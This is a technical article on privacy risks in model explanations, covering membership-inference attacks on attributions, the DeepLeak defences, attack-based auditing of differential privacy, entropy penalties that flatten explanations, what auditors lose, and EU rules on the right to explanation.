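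A £2,000 difference in income can change the probability of any report by a factor of at most 1.5. For a £50,000 difference, the maximum factor is about 22,000, so the report can easily reveal that Ben is not a high earner. The guarantee covers the worst case for every applicant, but it is strong only between similar applicants. The lender also has to decide what counts as similar, which is harder for a diagnosis than for an income.

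The noise scale is L/ε, where L is the most the attribution can change for each £1,000 of income. In the lender's formula, L is the weight on income. If a penalty reduces that weight from 1 to 0.1, the noise becomes ten times smaller, but so does the attribution. Shares of importance have no such limit. When an applicant is close to average on every feature, all the attributions are near zero, and a tiny change in income can move income's share from 0 to almost 1.

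For a neural network, the lender would need a proven limit on how fast the attributions can change, and an entropy penalty doesn't provide one. Metric differential privacy could give the explained record a worst-case guarantee and still let the applicant see the main reason for a decision, but nobody seems to have applied it to explanations yet.

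## How should a defence without a guarantee be tested?

When a defence has no proof, the only evidence for it is that attacks have failed, and an attack can fail because it was weak or because the test was too small. *DeepLeak*, from January 2026, is a useful case because it covers 15 explanation methods and gives enough detail to check. Ben Hmida and colleagues attacked explanations of image classifiers, altered the explanations, and attacked them again.

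### What DeepLeak changes

Five of the methods, including input gradients (also called saliency maps), have no settings to adjust. For these, the software clips large attributions to a fixed range, sets attributions below a threshold to zero (masking), and adds Gaussian noise. The other ten have settings, such as the number of patches LIME divides an image into, and the software searches for safer values.

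Ben Hmida and colleagues measure leakage as the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, for an attack that sees only the attributions. They report that the defences reduce leakage by 46.5 to 95%, although some results fell to zero. They also say the defences have no formal guarantee. The noise resembles that of the Gaussian mechanism, but the software sets its size by trial and error rather than from a proven sensitivity.

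The table compares some of their results with DP-SGD at ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 9 for the traffic signs. ProtoDash explains a prediction by showing representative records, and Anchors finds a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same.

| Explanation and dataset | No defence | DeepLeak's defence | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, CIFAR-100 | 18.84% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
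| Integrated Gradients, traffic signs | 43.52% | 15.88% | 0.39% |
| SHAP, traffic signs | 28.83% | 0.29% | 8.23% |
| LIME, traffic signs | 21.52% | 0.13% | 18.47% |
| ProtoDash, CIFAR-10 | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
| Anchors, CIFAR-10 | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |
| Anchors, CIFAR-100 | 43.32% | 20.02% | 62.32% |

The search for safer settings makes the defence look better than it is. It tries about 20 combinations, runs the attack on each, and favours those where the attack did worst. The chosen settings are therefore tuned against this one attack, and the lowest of 20 noisy measurements is low partly by luck. A fairer test would use one attack and one set of images to choose the settings, then a different attack and different images to measure leakage.

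### Membership or origin?

The attack may not be detecting membership. Ben Hmida and colleagues first trained it on members and non-members from the same source. On CIFAR-10, its true-positive rate was between 0.07% and 0.52% for seven explanation methods, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When they instead drew the non-members used to train the attack from a different source, the rates rose to between 0.95% and 10.38%.

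The paper argues that a real model's training data may differ from the data it is later used on. That is true, but the difference gives the attack something else to detect. If all the lender's training customers lived in one city and all the non-members in a richer one, an attacker could separate the two groups by their income attributions, even if the lender had never trained a model on either group. The paper doesn't make clear whether the non-members used to score the attack also came from a different source. If they did, some of the measured leakage may have nothing to do with training.

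One of their checks is consistent with this. They improved a CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new images from 45% to 80%, which should have made membership harder to detect. For six of the seven explanation methods, the true-positive rate changed by no more than 1.2 points. They conclude that the leakage comes mainly from the explanation methods, but reducing overfitting would also have little effect on an attack that recognised where images came from. Running the same attack on a model trained on neither group would help distinguish these two possibilities.

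### Why did masking work?

Ben Hmida and colleagues blame the leakage on sparse attributions, extreme gradients, and explanations that change a lot when the image changes slightly. But masking alone, which makes attributions sparser and made the saliency maps on the traffic signs respond 114% more strongly to small changes in the image, cut the maps' measured leakage from 5.48% to zero.

Perhaps sparsity matters only when it differs between members and non-members, and masking hides the difference. Or perhaps the attack failed because the masked maps differed from the ones it was trained on. A real attacker who knew about the masking would retrain the attack model on altered explanations, but the published algorithm takes an already trained model as input and includes no step for retraining it. If masking's protection is real, it is evidence against the idea that flatter attributions are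 safer.

The reported loss of usefulness, at most 3.3% on average, is also hard to interpret. The paper treats an explanation as more useful the less it changes when the image changes slightly, so a blank map for every image would get a perfect score. The paper calls the amount of change "sensitivity", which is different from the sensitivity used in differential privacy.

Adding noise alone improved the saliency maps' score on this measure by 88%. Fresh noise should on average make the maps of two similar images differ more, so the software may have reused the same noise or rescaled the maps. Ben Hmida and colleagues considered a measure of whether attributions match the model's behaviour, but rejected it because its values ranged from tens for some methods to tens of thousands for others. They could still have used it to compare each method's scores before and after the defence.

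### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

Differential privacy limits an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) to e^ε times its false-positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Rearranging this turns a successful attack into a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea proposed using attacks this way in 2020, according to *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026). For SHAP on the traffic signs, with δ close to zero, the lower bound on ε is ln(0.2883/0.001) ≈ 5.7 before DeepLeak's defence and ln(0.0029/0.001) ≈ 1.1 after it. The second figure shows only that the defended explanations have an ε of at least about 1.1, and a better attack might show that it is higher.

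*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also derives a corresponding bound from the attack's success at recognising non-members, ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), and uses the larger of the two. If the result exceeds the developer's claimed ε, the proof or the code contains an error. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) both use attacks to look for such errors.

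The bound is valid only if the test compares outputs from neighbouring datasets. In the procedure described in *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024), the tester runs the software many times on each of two such datasets and counts how often the output falls in a chosen set. To test explanations of a trained model, the tester would train the model with and without one record and explain the same input each time. DeepLeak instead compares different images, possibly from different sources, so its figures of 5.7 and 1.1 illustrate the calculation but aren't strict bounds.

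### Why DP-SGD did not stop every attack

With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the attack on Anchors still identified 42% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This does not contradict the guarantee, because it gives a lower bound on ε of only ln(0.42/0.001) ≈ 6.0. Even a perfect attack at that false-positive rate would give only ln(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9. To contradict ε = 8 with this formula, an attack would need a false-positive rate below about 0.034%.

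ProtoDash may also have gone outside the guarantee, if it took its examples from the training set.

Differences between image sources could explain the rest, because a model can satisfy the guarantee and still respond very differently to two kinds of image. On CIFAR-100, private training raised the true-positive rate for Anchors from 43% to 62%, which is hard to explain by memorisation. The fuller analysis by Gomez and colleagues gives a limit of only about 8% for simple Gaussian noise with ε = 8 and the same δ, so 42% would be surprising if the attack were detecting membership alone.

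### How many non-members does a test need?

DeepLeak's traffic-sign test had 1,500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only one false positive. That is too few to measure the rate, because an attack with one false positive in 1,500 could plausibly have a true rate as high as 0.37%.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* gives an extreme example in which an attack identifies one member out of N with no false positives, so the formula gives an infinite ε. Two more trials could add one false positive and one missed member, which would reduce the bound to zero. Testers therefore use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are confidence intervals for a proportion, and put the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate into the formula. If DeepLeak also tested 1,500 members, using these intervals lowers the 5.7 for SHAP to about 4.3 and the 1.1 to zero.

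| Non-members tested | False positives allowed at 0.1% | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | Even with no false positives, the true rate could be 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 3 | With no false positives, the true rate is very probably below 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | The rate, with a standard error of about a third |
| 100,000 | 100 | The rate, with a standard error of about a tenth |

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, also warns that estimates of ε vary enormously when the measured false-positive rate is very low. This problem affects TIER too, because Sharma, Fok and Thing used the same number of non-members for their traffic-sign results.

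### Testing the most exposed records

A larger test can still miss the people at greatest risk. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack identified about 4% of the images used in training overall, but detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

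Few researchers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues recommend canaries, which are records chosen to be as exposed as the worst real ones. They used 500 canaries and trained 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries. This gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about canaries the model never saw, so a 0.1% false-positive rate allows 16 false positives. Mislabelled images made good canaries for ordinary training, with a true-positive rate close to that of the most exposed image. The 500 most exposed real images reached only 63%, because few were as exposed as the worst one.

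The canaries have to suit the defence. A classifier built on self-supervised learning, which learns mostly from unlabelled images, barely memorises wrong labels, so mislabelled canaries made it look much safer than images from another collection did. The attack detected those images up to 65% of the time. Using them is fair in this design because each one is in the training set for half the models and absent for the rest, so its origin doesn't reveal whether a particular model was trained on it.

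Another defence, SELENA, trains several models on parts of the data and, for any given record, combines only the predictions of models that had not seen it. The attack's true-positive rate was 13.8% on mislabelled images alone, but rose to 52.7% when a duplicate could also be in the training data. A third defence, which trained its final model only on synthetic images, looked like the most private of the five on average, but the attack's true-positive rate on its canaries was 72.2%.

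*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses the same design on three datasets, with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models. However, *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that can affect tests with many models.

One error is to draw every training set from the same fixed pool. The models then vary less than they would with fresh data, so members and non-members look easier to separate than they are. If each model uses half the pool, the measured variance can be half its true value. An attack with a true AUC of 0.84 would then appear to have one of 0.92.

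The other error comes from using one threshold for everyone. Across 100 people, an average false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean that the attack wrongly flags one person 10% of the time and never flags the others wrongly. Using one threshold can change which defence looks more private. Jälkö and colleagues avoid this error by comparing each record's score with the scores it gets from models trained without it. Aerni and colleagues also pooled the guesses for their canaries, so their rankings are worth checking with this correction.

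### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack uses everything the attacker could know about the defence, as the attack that broke the HAMP defence did. If a defence alters explanations, the attacker should at least retrain the attack model on explanations with the same clipping, masking and noise applied.

Tests should also include repeated and slightly altered queries. Suppose the lender adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to Ben's income attribution of −17 each time it issues a report. An attacker learns little from one report, but the average of 100 reports has a standard error of only 1 point. The lender can stop this attack by storing the first noisy report and returning it each time, but the attacker can then get fresh noise by changing Ben's income by £1.

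Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing each output separately and then all of them together. Testing only the confidence scores could miss a weakness in MemGuard, which alters those scores to mislead membership attacks but leaves the explanations unchanged. Liu and colleagues' explanation-guided attack still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against it. In a later test by Sharma, Fok and Thing, where the attacker used Integrated Gradients, MemGuard reduced the attack's true-positive rate on traffic signs only from 36.1% to 33.2%.

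Two outputs can also disclose together what neither discloses alone. Suppose the lender hides the size of Ben's attributions and reports only signed shares, −0.85 for income and +0.05 for each of the other three features. An attacker who knows the lender's formula can't work out Ben's income from these shares alone, but can if they also see his score of 46, which is 14 points below average. The shares add up to −0.70, so the total size of the attributions is 14 divided by 0.70, or 20. The income attribution is therefore −17, which under the formula means Ben earns £23,000.

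### A test for the entropy penalty

The entropy penalty has not faced a test like this, and its original dataset of 20 houses is too small for one. Even with 64 models, it would give about 640 guesses about houses left out of training, too few for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A proper test needs data from many more households and could work as follows:

1. Choose 500 canary households and include a random half of them in each of 64 training sets. Give some of them another household's totals, so that a model can fit them only by memorising. Choose others that get nearly all their consumption from one appliance, because a penalty on the batch average can leave their attributions concentrated.
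2. Train 64 models with the entropy penalty, 64 with an ordinary penalty on large weights, 64 with DP-SGD and 64 with no defence. Tune the three defences to have the same forecast error.
3. Attack with full knowledge of the penalty, including its target and strength. The attacker trains shadow models with it and uses the exact attributions, their signs and sizes, the forecasts, and answers to slightly altered queries. High entropy may count as a sign of membership if the shadow models suggest it.
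4. Repeat the attack without explanations to measure how much they add.
5. Take households that were never in training and try to infer from their explanations whether the kettle was on at a given hour. Compare the results with guesses based on the forecast alone.

To pass, the entropy penalty should keep the attack's true-positive rate on the most exposed canaries clearly lower than under the ordinary weight penalty, and no higher than under DP-SGD. A small advantage would not count, because with about 16 false positives, the measured false-positive rate has a standard error of roughly a quarter of its value. The kettle guesses should also be no more accurate than they are without a defence.

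## What do flattening and noise cost an auditor?

A defence that withstands all of those attacks could still be a bad choice if it stops auditors from finding out what a model relies on. An auditor might be a regulator, a bank's compliance office or an outside researcher. What they lose depends on whether the defence changes the model or only the reported explanation.

| | Entropy penalty | Noise in the report | Private training |
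|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The model | The report | The model |
| Are the attributions exact for the model in use? | Yes | No, but the error has a known size | Yes |
| What an auditor can still infer | How the model in use weighs its features | Averages over many people, with error bars | How the model in use weighs its features |
| What an auditor can't infer | Which features would have dominated without the penalty | The reasons for one decision, if the noise protects the explained record | Which features would have dominated without the noise |

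An entropy penalty acts directly on the attributions that an auditor inspects, whereas private training with DP-SGD follows a published procedure that doesn't aim for any particular attributions. The two look alike in this table because both replace the model with a different one.

### A proxy that drops out of the report

Suppose a lender's new model has ten features. It never sees an applicant's ethnicity, but one feature, postcode, is a proxy for it, because people of different ethnicities tend to live in different places. Postcode has 40% of the importance and the other nine features have 6.7% each. The attribution entropy is

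0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.067) ≈ 2.87 bits

and the maximum for ten features is 3.32. (With natural logarithms, which many papers use, these figures are 1.99 and 2.30.)

An auditor who flags every feature with an average share above 20% will flag postcode. The lender then retrains with an entropy penalty strong enough to reach maximum entropy, which may reduce accuracy. Every feature then has a share of 10%, so the auditor flags nothing.

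The penalty doesn't have to push entropy to its maximum. When one of ten shares is 20%, the entropy can be at most 3.26 bits, so an average entropy above that guarantees that no feature's average share reaches 20%. A lender that knows the rule can choose its target α accordingly.

The flat report is accurate, but two very different models could produce it. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features scaled to vary equally, so each feature's share is proportional to its weight. The original model gives postcode a weight of 6 and the other nine features a weight of 1 each. The penalised model gives all ten a weight of 1.5. On average, applicants from one ethnic group are one unit worse off on postcode than everyone else.

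If the groups don't differ in any other way, the gap between their average scores falls from 6 points to 1.5. The model actually relies less on the proxy, and the penalty has made it fairer.

But postcode is usually correlated with income, housing and much else. If the group is also one unit worse off on each of the other nine features, the gap is 15 points both before the penalty (6 + 9) and after it (10 × 1.5). The model has only spread its reliance on postcode across correlated features. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in people's ability to repay, but an auditor needs to know that it remains.

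The auditor needs signed attributions and each applicant's ethnicity to tell these cases apart. An applicant's SHAP values add up to the difference between their score and the average score, so the auditor can average each feature's attributions within each group and subtract one group's averages from the other's. In the first case, postcode accounts for 1.5 points of the gap and the other features for nothing. In the second, each of the ten features accounts for 1.5 points. The auditor can find that 15-point gap by adding up the contributions, but would miss it by looking only for one feature with a large share.

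Ethnicity may be the harder of the two to get, because US credit law generally bars creditors from collecting demographic information about applicants. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* and argue that such rules can end up supporting discrimination.

### Error bars for noise, but not for flattening

If the lender adds noise to its report, it can publish the noise's scale without weakening the privacy guarantee, and the auditor can use that scale to calculate error bars. Laplace noise of scale b stays within about 3b of zero 95% of the time. To protect each of 100 explained applicants with ε = 1, the lender needs to add noise of scale 2/100 = 0.02 to its average shares. A reported 40% for postcode then means a true average between about 34% and 46% for those applicants, well above the 20% limit.

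The error bars are much wider for small groups. With 20 applicants from a minority, the noise scale is 0.1, and if the reported figure is 40%, the true one could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. For a single transaction, as with DP-FedSHAP, the noise can hide the attributions completely.

Error bars also account only for the added noise. Datta and colleagues cite an analysis of differential privacy in the US census, which found that the reported populations of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people fell by an average of 34%. Laplace noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so a consistent fall probably came from some other step in the processing, which an auditor would also need to know about.

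Nobody can calculate the original shares from a flat report, because a model that once gave 40% of the importance to income would produce the same ten shares of 10% as a model that was flat from the start. The lender can fairly reply that the flat model makes the decisions, so there is nothing to recover. That is a good answer to an applicant contesting a decision, but it doesn't tell an auditor whether the penalty removed the reliance on postcode or spread it across other features.

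### Flat explanations count as complex

Interpretability researchers usually want explanations that concentrate importance on a few features, but the penalty spreads it more evenly. Bhatt, Weller and Moura use entropy to measure complexity in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, so an explanation that gives every feature equal importance counts as complex even if it is faithful to the model.

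They also designed software to keep entropy low when it combines explanations from several methods. Simple averaging can raise entropy. If one method gives two features the attributions (−1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), both explanations have zero entropy, but their average of (−0.5, 0.5) has the maximum of 1 bit. One of their procedures therefore moves each explanation towards the average only while its entropy keeps falling.

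More recent papers still favor concentrated explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* applies the idea to shortened lists, arguing that even the top few features should have clearly different scores. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, also counts the features with more than a negligible share. If shares below 8% are negligible, flattening raises the count for the lender's explanation from one to ten. A developer could therefore report the same rise in entropy as better privacy or as a worse explanation.

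*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that entropy is convenient to compute as a measure of simplicity but may not match how people think about complexity. For example, "all ten factors counted about equally" is easy to understand, even though near-equal weights have close to the highest possible entropy.

A flat explanation is not very useful to someone who wants a loan. Ben can see from his −17 for income what to work on. If the 14 points between his score and the average were spread evenly over ten features, each would account for 1.4 points, and he would have to improve a little at everything. A flat explanation also gives the lender more freedom to choose which reasons to mention. This matters in the US, where lenders must explain credit refusals to consumers, partly to prevent discrimination.

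### Explanations that change on each request

If the software adds fresh noise to each explanation, the same applicant gets a different one on every request. Cresswell argues that this undermines the premise that people can learn the true reasons for a prediction. Reusing a stored explanation makes the answers consistent but no more accurate.

Ordinary SHAP explanations already vary between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same trained models five times, drawing a new sample of 100 reference records each time. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset with ten features, two runs disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time. A better sampling method reduced this only to 32.0%. Explanations were more stable on two smaller datasets, where the feature that was most important overall came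 first in 96 to 97% of runs. But even high-confidence predictions could have unstable explanations.

The attributions themselves changed little between runs. When several features have similar attributions, tiny errors can reorder them, and Hwang and colleagues think this explains the pattern. Flattening should make the problem worse, although they didn't test this. Suppose two features have true shares of 10.1% and 9.9%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of half a percentage point. Their order would be wrong in about 39% of runs. With shares of 40% and 6.7%, it would almost never be wrong.

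Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the whole range of results. This is good advice for an auditor with confidential access and enough computing time. One run for 9,000 people in the credit data took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. In public reports, the advice conflicts with privacy, because each further run discloses more about the reference records.

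Making SHAP more stable doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random sample with a fixed number of typical records, found by grouping similar records. This greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the credit data, in 89% of comparisons the three most important features differed substantially from those found with the full reference data. With random samples, this happened in 6% of comparisons.

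### Privacy as an excuse

A lender could use privacy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Datta and colleagues warn that people may see masking and noise as ways to manipulate results. They also describe "fairwashing", using explanations to make an unfair model look fair, and cite work in which researchers trained a model to hide its discrimination from LIME and SHAP.

An entropy penalty resembles this technique because both change training in a way that alters how explanations look. The penalised model's attributions are still true of that model, whereas fairwashed explanations mislead people about how the model works. But an auditor who sees only flat attributions can't tell whether the lender wanted to protect its customers or hide a proxy.

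Comparing explanations across groups may help the auditor. Ferry and colleagues report that explanations are often less faithful for minority groups. A penalty on the batch average could add to such differences because it may flatten some people's attributions more than others'. If explanations are flat mainly for the group whose rejections are in dispute, the auditor should ask why.

The auditor should also ask for a privacy claim that someone can check. For differential privacy, that means ε, δ and whose records they protect. Cresswell points out that non-specialists find ε and δ hard to use and calls for plain-language standards. An error bar in percentage points would be a first step. An entropy penalty has no ε, so the lender should provide the results of attacks that took the penalty into account.

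### Different reports for different readers

The lender could publish noisy averages and show auditors the exact attributions under a confidentiality agreement. Manna and Sett propose a similar arrangement for chest X-rays, in which a doctor reviews the prediction and its explanation before the patient receives either.

Public averages can hide whether individual explanations are concentrated or flat. If ten applicants each have all their importance on a different feature, every feature's average share is 10%, just as in a completely flat model. Also publishing the average attribution entropy would distinguish the two cases, because it is zero in the first and 3.32 bits in the second. With 5,000 applicants, replacing one record changes this average by at most 0.0007 bits, so it needs very little noise, but publishing it adds to the total ε.

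Confidential access also has drawbacks. It excludes journalists and most researchers, and the auditor's files could leak. Published findings could expose someone if they describe an individual case, so the auditor should use noisy averages in the findings too.

This arrangement works well when the lender adds noise to its reports, because the exact attributions still exist. It helps much less with an entropy penalty, because the penalised model's exact attributions are flat too. The auditor can still calculate the gap between groups, but to see what the penalty changed, they need its strength λ, its target α, and the attributions of a second model trained on the same data with λ = 0.

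The lender should train several models with the penalty and several without, because the random seed used in training also affects explanations. Hwang and colleagues found that, on the smaller datasets, a new seed generally changed explanations more than a new reference sample did. If postcode has about 40% of the importance in every unpenalised model and 10% in every penalised one, the penalty is almost certainly responsible for the difference. The auditor can then compare the gaps between groups to check whether the penalty made the model fairer.

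The penalty's supporters expect the unpenalised model to leak, so publishing its individual attributions could expose the people the penalty was supposed to protect. Publishing noisy averages would protect the applicants whose decisions were explained, but not the training records, unless the lender had also trained that model privately. The safest option is to show the unpenalised model's results only to the auditor. The auditor should also check how the lender trained it, since a lender with something to hide could supply a misleading comparison.

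### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. Whoever uses the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the "main elements of the decision" (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). A lender whose model gives ten features equal importance might struggle to identify those main elements.

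It isn't clear whether people can rely on this right yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legal news site Mondaq lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The regulation didn't mention Article 86. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, duties that the amendments don't address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

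A lender could still argue that it isn't bound, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before its high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly.

The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people a right to information about the logic behind automated decisions. This right covers decisions made solely by automated means, whereas Article 86 also applies when a human takes part, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check (case C-203/22). It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Giving them a complex formula isn't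 enough, but describing how different data would have changed the result may be.

An attribution that is mostly noise would probably fail that test, but a flat attribution might pass because the flat model is the one the lender applied. If a full explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the ruling requires the company to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

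The GDPR can also apply to the model itself. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it's very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain that data through queries. Higher attribution entropy doesn't show this, but tests using realistic attacks, or a differential privacy guarantee, could provide evidence.

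The 2026 regulation makes one part of the auditor's job easier by letting more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the companies must follow strict safeguards. They could use this data to measure the gap between groups, which the flat shares hide.

Regulators also have some access to the evidence. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and can appoint outside auditors. These powers cover only systems it supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms, so a lender's credit model would normally fall to a national authority. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through that authority, but only those the Act requires someone to create or keep. If the lender never trained a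 model without the entropy penalty, these bodies may have nothing to compare the flattened model with.
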